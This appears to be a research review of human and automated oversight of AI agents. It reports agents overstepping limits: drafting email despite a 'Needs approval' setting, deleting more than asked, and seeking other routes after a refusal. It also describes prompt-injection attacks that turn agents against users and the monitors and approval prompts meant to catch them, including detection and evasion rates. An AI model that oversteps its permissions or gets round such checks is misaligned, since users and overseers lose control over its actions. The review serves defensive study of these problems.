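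Even in the cases where the defect remained, participants were usually confident, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Neither gaze nor the physiological measures reliably distinguished the successes from the failures, so a product that tracked its users' eyes might not detect when they had stopped thinking. Time was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

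An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task that had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second result comes from just six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds, a single success may be enough to restore a person's trust, and an agent that has just been deceived will usually have completed many tasks correctly before that.

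Reviewing finished code is different from answering an approval prompt. The participants were looking for programming errors rather than attacks, and their success rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task. But they missed most of the defects even though they had several minutes and could test the code, whereas a person answering a prompt usually has a few seconds and one command to look at. Some participants asked the agent to check its own work, which would be even less reliable if an attacker had deceived the agent.

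Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions actually performed. They checked no more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the feedback probably helped, and people rarely get feedback after answering an approval prompt. Someone who approves a program that quietly copies passwords sees nothing go wrong, just as if the program were harmless. Ransomware makes the mistake obvious, but only after the files are unusable.

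## Can people tell when their agent has been turned against them?

In agent-mediated deception, an attacker deceives an agent and, through it, the person who trusts it. For example, an agent deceived by a false error report may repeat the attacker's claims to its user in its own words.

### How it differs from phishing

A phishing message poses as one from a trusted sender, such as a bank or employer, to trick the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which deception through an AI agent differs from phishing. Phishing usually arrives uninvited, so a wary recipient asks whether it is safe. Someone who has given an agent a task is waiting for the result, and so asks whether the task is done. A phisher also has to deceive the person directly, whereas an attacker who works through an agent deceives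 the agent first, and the agent then passes the deception on.

The usual advice about phishing is of little use against a hijacked agent. People who follow it look for an odd sender's address or an unexpected request, but the message comes from the real agent, in its usual window, about a job they asked for.

Some phishing also comes from a trusted source, such as a colleague's hijacked email account, so the contrast is slightly overstated. But the recipient can phone the colleague, who will say they never sent the message. A user who asks a deceived agent whether it is sure may only get the same answer again, because the attacker's text is still in the record the agent works from. Li and colleagues did not test phishing alongside their own attacks, so their results can't show which is harder to spot.

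People are also inclined to believe automated systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. It adds that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own, and someone who has delegated a task nearly always sees the system's decision first.

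### The 303-person study

Li and colleagues recruited 303 paid participants through the research website Prolific. Each spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, answering email or comparing fares. They were not told beforehand that every task included an attack on the agent. In the hiring task, text planted in a CV raised one applicant's ranking. In a medical task, the agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. In the email task, it sent personal information to the attacker and deleted the evidence. The attacks had worked on the agent's model, GPT-4o, in 98.9% of trial runs, so almost every participant was working with a compromised agent.

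Each participant got one of three levels of warning. The weakest was a single notice at the start, and only 24% of those who got it said they had seen it. The second was a small reminder beside every reply. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when suspicious output appeared, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

With the weakest warning, participants noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time and correctly identified the attack 2.7% of the time. They noticed something wrong 20% of the time with the reminders and 25% with the alerts. Correct identification seems to have reached 17.2% with the alerts, although the passage giving that figure labels it a rate of noticing.

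The researchers defined "noticed" loosely, counting anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when a questionnaire asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how often people would have answered "unsure" about an agent that hadn't been attacked. The 2.7% is probably closer to the share who would have known what to do about the attack.

Perhaps the most discouraging result is that even when suspicious output came with an alert, people still reported nothing unusual three times out of four. A real product would also need a way to decide which output was suspicious, which these researchers already knew because they had planted the attacks.

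### What the percentages count

According to the abstract, "only 8.6% of participants" perceived the attacks, but the figure is almost certainly a percentage of tasks. The results table lists 183 people under the weakest warning, and no whole number of people out of 183 rounds to 8.6%. Each person completed three tasks, for a total of 549, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other rates also match whole numbers of tasks, and the combined counts give the paper's overall rate of 14.1%.

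| Warning | People | Tasks where something was noticed | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 183 | 47 of 549 (8.6%) | 14 of 207 (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder with each reply | 60 | 36 of 180 (20.0%) | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 45 of 180 (25.0%) | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

Another table puts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, in the group that perceived an attack, presumably at least once in their three tasks. That is still a poor result, but it is considerably better than "8.6% of people noticed" would suggest.

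Both stronger warnings worked better than the single notice, and chance would not easily explain the difference, even allowing for each person contributing three tasks. The reminders and the alerts differed by only nine tasks, which could well be chance.

The text also describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the sizes in the tables reproduce the overall rate. If the researchers did not assign people to those groups at random, differences between the groups could account for some of the apparent effect of the warnings.

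The sample questionnaire asks whether the person noticed anything, then describes the manipulation and asks how serious it was. If participants filled one out after each task, they would have known about the first attack before answering about the second. This would probably have made them more suspicious, so people given no warning might notice even less.

The order of the questions also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Participants rated the attack in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time with the weakest warning. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that people know a task is risky but fail to act on that knowledge. But participants gave their ratings after learning what had happened, so the ratings don't show what they knew while working.

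### Do experts do worse?

Li and colleagues also report an "Expert's Paradox", in which technical professionals notice less than other people. They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound.

The professionals had a lower rate under every warning, but the differences are small. There were 69 professionals and 114 others under the weakest warning, 29 and 31 with the reminders, and 21 and 39 with the alerts. Li and colleagues report no significance test. If we combine the three warning groups and treat every task as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if there were no real difference. The tasks were not independent, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker than that.

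The paper calls the paradox most dramatic in the two coding tasks. When an agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. In a code review, the figures were 9.1% and 13.5%. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but 8.1% and 13.5% match 3 and 5 people out of 37, so the gaps may reflect only a few people.

It is also unclear who counted as an expert. The table lists 119 "domain professionals", the same as the number of participants who worked in IT, so IT workers seem to have counted as professionals even when they reviewed a medical report. The people they were compared with were not beginners, since the coding tasks went to participants with relevant backgrounds.

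A result on education supports the claim somewhat better. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed something in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. But participants aged 35 or over also noticed less than younger ones, and the analysis covers only one factor at a time, so age might explain part of the difference. An advanced degree is also not the same as technical expertise.

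Other research suggests, in contrast, that expertise helps. When Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers code with silent defects, the seven who rated themselves advanced fixed 57% of them, the 23 intermediates 39%, and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, and the defects were not attacks. Still, knowing the subject probably helps people judge whether the work is right, even if it does little to help them notice that someone has manipulated the agent.

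Experts can rely on agents too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise software agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some of the developers trusted the agent's plan to show what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. They also report that experts are especially likely to over-rely on agents just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses one to write in an unfamiliar programming language. This suggests that expertise doesn't reliably protect people from over-reliance, but it doesn't show that expertise makes the problem worse.

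Three quarters of Li and colleagues' participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI, but they were no more likely to notice something wrong than the rest. People who had heard of or experienced AI errors did somewhat better than those who hadn't (9.5% noticed, against 5.0%). The strongest predictor of noticing was whether participants said the agent's output matched their expectations. But they answered that question after the task, when anyone who had noticed something odd would naturally say it didn't.

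### From spotting bad output to refusing a command

Most of these tasks tested whether people noticed that an agent's work was corrupted. None required them to allow or refuse a harmful command, so the 8.6% doesn't imply an unsafe approval rate of 91.4%.

An approval prompt has some advantages. It appears before the harm and concerns one specific action, and a person can refuse a suspicious command without working out who is behind it. Participants in this study had to find the problem themselves, sometimes with very little evidence. In the travel task, for example, the agent added $10 to a rival company's fare. Someone reading the comparison would have seen two believable prices and would have had to look up the fare to discover the deception.

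But real prompts arrive far more often than the alerts did, and approval fatigue could undo much of the benefit of interrupting people. The deceived agent may also add its own explanation to the prompt. The malicious package recommendation was the most similar to the false repairs that Tenet Security demonstrated, and hardly anyone noticed it under the weakest warning.

A believable explanation can mislead people even when no attacker is involved. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on checking a web agent's work. One participant, checking an order for a pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable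 process. If an attacker disguises a harmful program as a repair, the agent will also have a reasonable-sounding process to report.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured refusals directly, but its commands were openly dangerous and no deceived agent vouched for them. Li and colleagues' study had deceived agents but no commands to refuse. A study in which people could refuse commands from deceived agents would tell us much more about ransomware. Both results so far are low, but multiplying or averaging them wouldn't predict the result of such a study.

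### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 22 people faced 16 manipulative website designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or trick questions about sharing data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recorded videos. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement.

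People avoided ten of the 16 designs more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, and two less often. Everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, which seems to count those four ties as improvements. The simple average of the avoidance rates across designs was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people supervising the agent. Only about 10 to 12 people faced each design in each condition, so the results for individual designs are rough.

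Some of this result is due to the agent, Operator, which the researchers chose because it performed best in an earlier test without supervision. In that test, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The study therefore shows that people did better with a good agent than alone, but not that their supervision made the agent perform better than it would have unsupervised.

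The five designs where Operator had stopped to ask are the most relevant to approval prompts, because the outcome depended most on the person. On average, people avoided these designs 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. They avoided pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time, but an unnecessary demand to register an account only 25% of the time. Several regarded that demand as normal, and people seem to find it hard to object to something they have often accepted before.

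Participants often protected themselves without recognising the manipulation, stopping the task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They nearly always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This is encouraging, though they faced only a few such requests in an hour-long session.

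Supervision also narrowed participants' attention. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and sometimes missed an action as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants watched a video and could not explore the page themselves, which may have exaggerated the effect. However, a user who is doing something else while the agent works would probably see even less.

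These websites were trying to manipulate anyone who used them, and the person could see the same page as the agent. Users may never see planted instructions, though, and if the agent carries out a fake repair, they may notice nothing unexpected that would make them stop it.

A later study by several of the same researchers suggests that noticing a problem is only part of the difficulty. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four methods. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see. Planning-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve how people intervened to the same degree.

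### What warnings and practice changed

Li and colleagues argue that the best way to teach people about these attacks is to let them experience one safely, and propose using their test environment as a "security flight simulator". Their main evidence is that, among participants who received one of the two stronger warnings and noticed an attack, over 90% said they would be more cautious in future. These participants had just learned that their agent had deceived them, and the figure excludes everyone who missed the attack. The researchers did not test whether participants behaved differently with another agent afterwards.

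The noticing rate rose from 8.6% to 20% or 25% while the warnings were in use, which doesn't show that anyone learned to manage without them. With alerts, the rate rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how hard it was to check the agent's work, which is plausible, though only about 20 people did each task with alerts.

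Warnings may also reassure people who miss the attack. Participants who received a stronger warning but still missed the attack often said they trusted AI more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". They had taken it as a sign that the system was protecting them.

The best evidence that experience changes behaviour comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants improved in the second round after seeing their earlier results. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks, said that failing one "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Yet average confidence on the defective tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5, so confidence ratings alone would not have shown most of the improvement. Both rounds took place in the same session, so the study can't show whether the better checking would have lasted until the next day.

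## What must an approval prompt show for approval to mean anything?

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the commands were openly dangerous, so anyone who read the prompt had enough evidence to refuse. Other harmful actions look ordinary on their own, so reading the prompt more carefully would not reveal the harm.

### A permitted step in a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

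The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name looks normal. A careful user could check all three, approve the request, and still send the auditor the data they had meant to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request itself. In the invoice example, the evidence is in an earlier step that a conventional approval prompt doesn't show.

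### What the reviewer needs to know

To judge the request properly, the user needs to know what they originally allowed, what exactly the agent is about to do, where the idea came from, what the action and the earlier steps achieve together, and whether anyone can undo it. A conventional prompt partly describes the action and usually leaves out the other four.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that the approval prompt quote the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. They also want the prompt to name the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from a separate record instead of the agent's own description. If any of these details change after the review, the system should check again. Many practitioners would probably welcome this, since about 63% of the 115 people Salerno and colleagues surveyed sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they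 claimed.

The prompt would connect the agent's steps so that the reviewer could see their combined effect. In the invoice example, it would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer could open the recorded events behind each claim. The prompt would not label the action a violation, because judging it against the original restriction is the reviewer's job.

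Where the agent got the idea for an action is harder to show. A developer might treat a request to install a component differently if they knew the advice came from an error report that strangers can write to. The harness can list everything the agent has read, but the model processes all of it as one sequence, so the list doesn't show which passage led to the request. Listing the outside material the agent has read since the user's last message might be a reasonable substitute, though Hossain and colleagues did not test this. Their summary for the invoice example shows where the data in the attachment came from, but leaves out the vendor's note that led the agent to include it.

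Their design principles also leave out reversibility, which matters a lot to practitioners. Salerno and colleagues point out that deleting a file is much less risky if the user can easily restore it. They suggest that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. This information would have to be reliable, because telling a user that a backup exists would be dangerous if the agent could damage the backup too.

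An approval prompt should also make clear what a refusal covers, since agents often look for another way to do something after a user says no. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, a user might block one attempt to read a password file and then be asked to approve a different action with the same purpose.

### Eighty reviewers and four interfaces

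Hossain and colleagues built their principles into an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger and compared it with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, which gave 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmless, and half would have broken a restriction the user had set. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

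| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt: short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt: adds the exact details of the tool call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log: adds the user's restriction and every earlier event in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
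| Ledger: the same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People gave fewer than half as many unsafe approvals with the ledger as with the conventional prompt. The full log alone reduced the number from 66 to 39, so about three quarters of the total reduction came from giving people more information.

The ledger and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them measures the effect of organising those facts. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as task type and length, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the log. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true difference under the statistical model, ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The ledger is probably somewhat better than the log, but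 the study can't rule out that organising the facts makes no difference or makes approval decisions slightly worse.

The researchers did not register their plan for this exploratory analysis in advance, and they don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually cautious volunteers could have affected the results. The evidence that people need more than a short description is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular layout.

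The layout may help, though. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of those who answered the questions on permissions wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, but 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information, so people may ask for a complete log and then not read it.

The ledger did not help with every kind of violation. In the longest workflows, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. These groups of requests were small and overlapping, so the differences are only suggestive. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

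### What a fuller prompt costs

A decision took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt. That would add roughly 28 minutes a day for a developer who answers 100 prompts. Ratings on a standard workload questionnaire also rose, from 27.3 to 43.0. Decisions were slightly faster with the ledger than with the full log, but about as demanding.

People also refused more harmless requests with the ledger (17 of 120) than with the conventional prompt (10 of 120). The difference between the ledger and the log was too small to be sure of. The adjusted estimate was 1.7 percentage points fewer approvals with the ledger (95% credible interval: 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more). Hossain and colleagues therefore don't claim that the ledger leaves legitimate work unaffected.

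These refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the study's rates, people using the ledger would refuse about 142 harmless requests in every 1,000 requests and stop the harmful one about three times out of four. Few users would tolerate that for long. By Anthropic's published figures, Claude Code users refuse only 3% to 7% of prompts.

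Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers learned that refusing was often right. They made only 12 decisions, in about 20 minutes. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, so the 24.2% is probably too optimistic for everyday work.

It would make sense to reserve the fuller prompt for actions with serious consequences, such as sending data outside a company or deleting the only copy of something. Half a minute is reasonable for a decision like that but too long for permission to run a routine test. The software would still have to recognise which actions are serious, and an attacker would try to make a harmful action look routine.

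### Where the statement comes from

The volunteers saw only correct statements about consequences. In a real product, software would have to work out the consequences, and a violation it missed would not appear on the reviewer's screen. Hossain and colleagues tested their software separately.

It records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files come from which. It doesn't read the agent's own account of its work, because that account may repeat the attacker's claims.

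When an agent makes a new file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor keeps the ancestry *L* of every input:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

A file called report.csv thus remains linked to the raw invoice rows despite its name. But a legitimate file of totals comes from the same rows, so a file's source alone can't show whether the file is permitted. The monitor also has to compare how the agent produced the file with the user's restriction. It then classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown, so that an action isn't treated as safe when evidence is missing.

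In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It detected 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's own restriction, leaving only general warnings about sensitive actions, the monitor detected just 30 of the 80 cumulative violations and raised 15 false alarms.

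The monitor did worse when the attacks were designed to evade it, detecting 60 of the 80 cumulative violations, and when its records were incomplete, detecting 51. Ordinary tools may not supply complete records.

The researchers also tried using the monitor to block actions without asking anyone. Two small language models then carried out unauthorised actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 and 58 when the system approved everything. Each model finished only four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. When records were incomplete, however, one model finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks, because the monitor blocked actions that it could not assess. These were scripted tests with a limited set of tools, so the results may not carry over to a company's own systems.

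A confident but wrong statement could also do more harm than a tedious log, because it might persuade a reviewer not to look further. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose a follow-up study in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

### What commercial agents let users control

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents by setting permissions, giving the agents tasks and then trying to withdraw the permissions.

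Four of the five products offered a fixed set of choices. The Claude chatbot, for example, let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". These choices can control whether an agent sends email, but they can't express a restriction such as "summary totals only". A user can write that restriction into the request, but enforcing it may then depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to deceive. Six of the proposed systems accepted rules in ordinary language, which gives users a place to record such limits.

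The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode required permission to do so. Chat mode asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance.

Even with "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Someone who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked, although creating a draft is fairly harmless and many users might be glad not to see the prompt. The only way to prevent the behaviour was to block the tool.

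The researchers also found no way to revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder within the app once a user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it if the user reopened them. Codex users explicitly chose whether to use its automatic reviewer, but their choice applied to every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to question the user constantly or to make automatic decisions that the user can't easily see or control. They also checked 21 proposed systems for little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. Commercial products were generally better at this.

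These products change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect their internal rules, so some details may already be out of date. The survey also didn't measure how well people understood the prompts. It does show that an approval setting can make people feel in control when they have little control, as in Yan's study.

### Who is responsible after the user clicks "approve"?

Researchers have shown that an approval prompt can misdescribe the action that follows. Companies disagree about whether this is a product flaw or a risk the user has accepted.

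Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reports that the cloud-security company Wiz told six vendors about such a problem in early 2026. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings in July. Anthropic called the scenario "outside our threat model", arguing that a user who trusts a directory and approves an edit is responsible for that decision.

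Anthropic nevertheless added a warning around the time of Wiz's disclosure, and current versions of Claude Code handle the situation differently, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. ITPro also reports that there was no evidence of criminal use.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reports that Microsoft closed an earlier report about misleading approval dialogs without a fix because the behaviour did not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Anthropic classified a similar report as informational.

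There is a reasonable argument for holding the user responsible. A coding agent has to run code from the project it works on, and its maker can't vouch for every project on the internet, so the user who opens a project must decide whether to trust it. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a reply in which Anthropic says that its model "places the security boundary at the trust decision", and that Microsoft's VS Code editor works the same way. Asking again at every later step would also create more prompts for people to ignore.

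But this argument depends on users knowing what their trust permits. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes a dispute in May 2026 between Anthropic and the security company Adversa AI. Anthropic held that accepting the trust dialog meant consenting to everything in the project. Adversa AI questioned whether the dialog gave developers enough information about what they were accepting, though it did not object to making trust the dividing line.

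The four products in that dispute showed users different information. Google's Gemini CLI named the helper programs that a project would start, Cursor's tool mentioned them in general terms, and GitHub's Copilot CLI did not mention them. Claude Code asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it. An earlier version had warned that the project could run code, and had let the user trust the folder without allowing the helper programs. Anthropic's documentation now describes a separate approval prompt for these programs.

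Anthropic has accepted that a dialog's wording can be a security problem. In a September 2025 advisory (GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, 2025), it conceded that a trust warning in Claude Code "did not properly document" what accepting it allowed, and changed the text. That seems hard to reconcile with the view that clicking "yes" counts as approval whatever the dialog says.

Amazon handled a similar case differently. One of the two problems described in AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) arises only if the user agrees to trust the workspace, but Amazon still treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it. A product can therefore be flawed even when an attack requires the user's agreement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Amazon's fix gives developers a separate chance to reject a command before it runs.

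Responsibility should probably be divided between the user and the company that wrote the software. A user can fairly be expected to decide whether to trust a stranger's project if the dialog explains what trust allows. But a user generally can't tell when a prompt misdescribes an action. The company is in a much better position to prevent that error because it can check the description against what the software is about to do.

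But accuracy would not be enough. In the invoice example, a prompt could correctly name the tool, the file and the recipient and still omit the fact that mattered. Companies can't list every fact about every action, but they could reasonably include what the user has expressly forbidden and any evidence that the action would cause it.

Consent can also become outdated. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a remote tool can change after a user approves it, so the original approval may no longer apply. One-time consent for skills has the same weakness. The warning is in some tension with Anthropic's reply, quoted by Immersive Labs, that trust in a project extends to content that arrives later.

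Finally, an accurate prompt is useful only to someone who can understand it. Anthropic expects most Claude Code users to be developers who can judge a command, but doesn't think office workers using Claude Cowork should have to. If Anthropic is right, an office worker's approval of a technical command is weak evidence of informed consent, even when the prompt shows the command in full.

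## Can an automatic reviewer do better than a person?

An automatic reviewer applies the same check to the five-hundredth action of the day as to the first. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's reviewer blocked 89% of the openly dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. It is much less clear how a reviewer compares with a careful person, or how well it catches a harmful action that looks like part of the job.

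### What the reviewer sees

Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in a setting called auto mode, which lets the agent read files and make routine edits inside the project without review. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, which decides whether the user's request covers the action and checks it against a list of serious harms. Anthropic described more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders or weakening security settings, and the list has since grown. Two of the current default rules are relevant to ransomware. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the reviewer blocks downloading and running outside code, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

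Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow-rules, such as permission to run any Python program. Otherwise, many of the riskiest commands would never reach the reviewer.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and withholds the results because they can contain planted instructions. A person answering an approval prompt, by contrast, often relies on the agent's explanation.

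A separate check scans what the tools return and, if something looks like planted instructions, warns the agent to be suspicious of it and keep to what the user asked for. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan, deceive the agent, and get it to propose an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never read the attacker's text.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

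OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is called Auto-review. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, and the reviewer judges only requests to go beyond it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewer answers the same requests a person would otherwise answer.

### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers. It became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Sessions on some plans, including Enterprise, still start with manual approval, according to Anthropic's documentation.

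In March, Anthropic presented auto mode as a safer alternative to skipping approval altogether, but conceded that it was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. By August, it was arguing that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Both claims can be true, because the average user in its data was not checking carefully.

The March comparison still matters because many users had already turned their prompts off. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested settings that skip confirmations on several coding agents, all running the same model. Attack success rose from 29.2% to 95.6% when they turned these settings on. Such settings are often called "auto-approve", so they are easy to confuse with auto mode, but they remove the check, while auto mode gives it to another model.

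### The March error rates

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, for example by deleting more than the user had asked for. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. None of the cases is described as an attack, and most involved an agent going too far to be helpful.

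In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work has not necessarily agreed to everything the agent might delete. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

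Blocking 0.4% of harmless actions is low enough to be practical. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would therefore be mistakes, but a mistaken block usually only makes the agent try something else.

This also makes it hard to judge a reviewer by how often it intervenes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at an error rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if each consisted of 26 harmless actions, since 1 − 0.996^26 is about 10%.

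### Apollo's attacks and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across these and the shared attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

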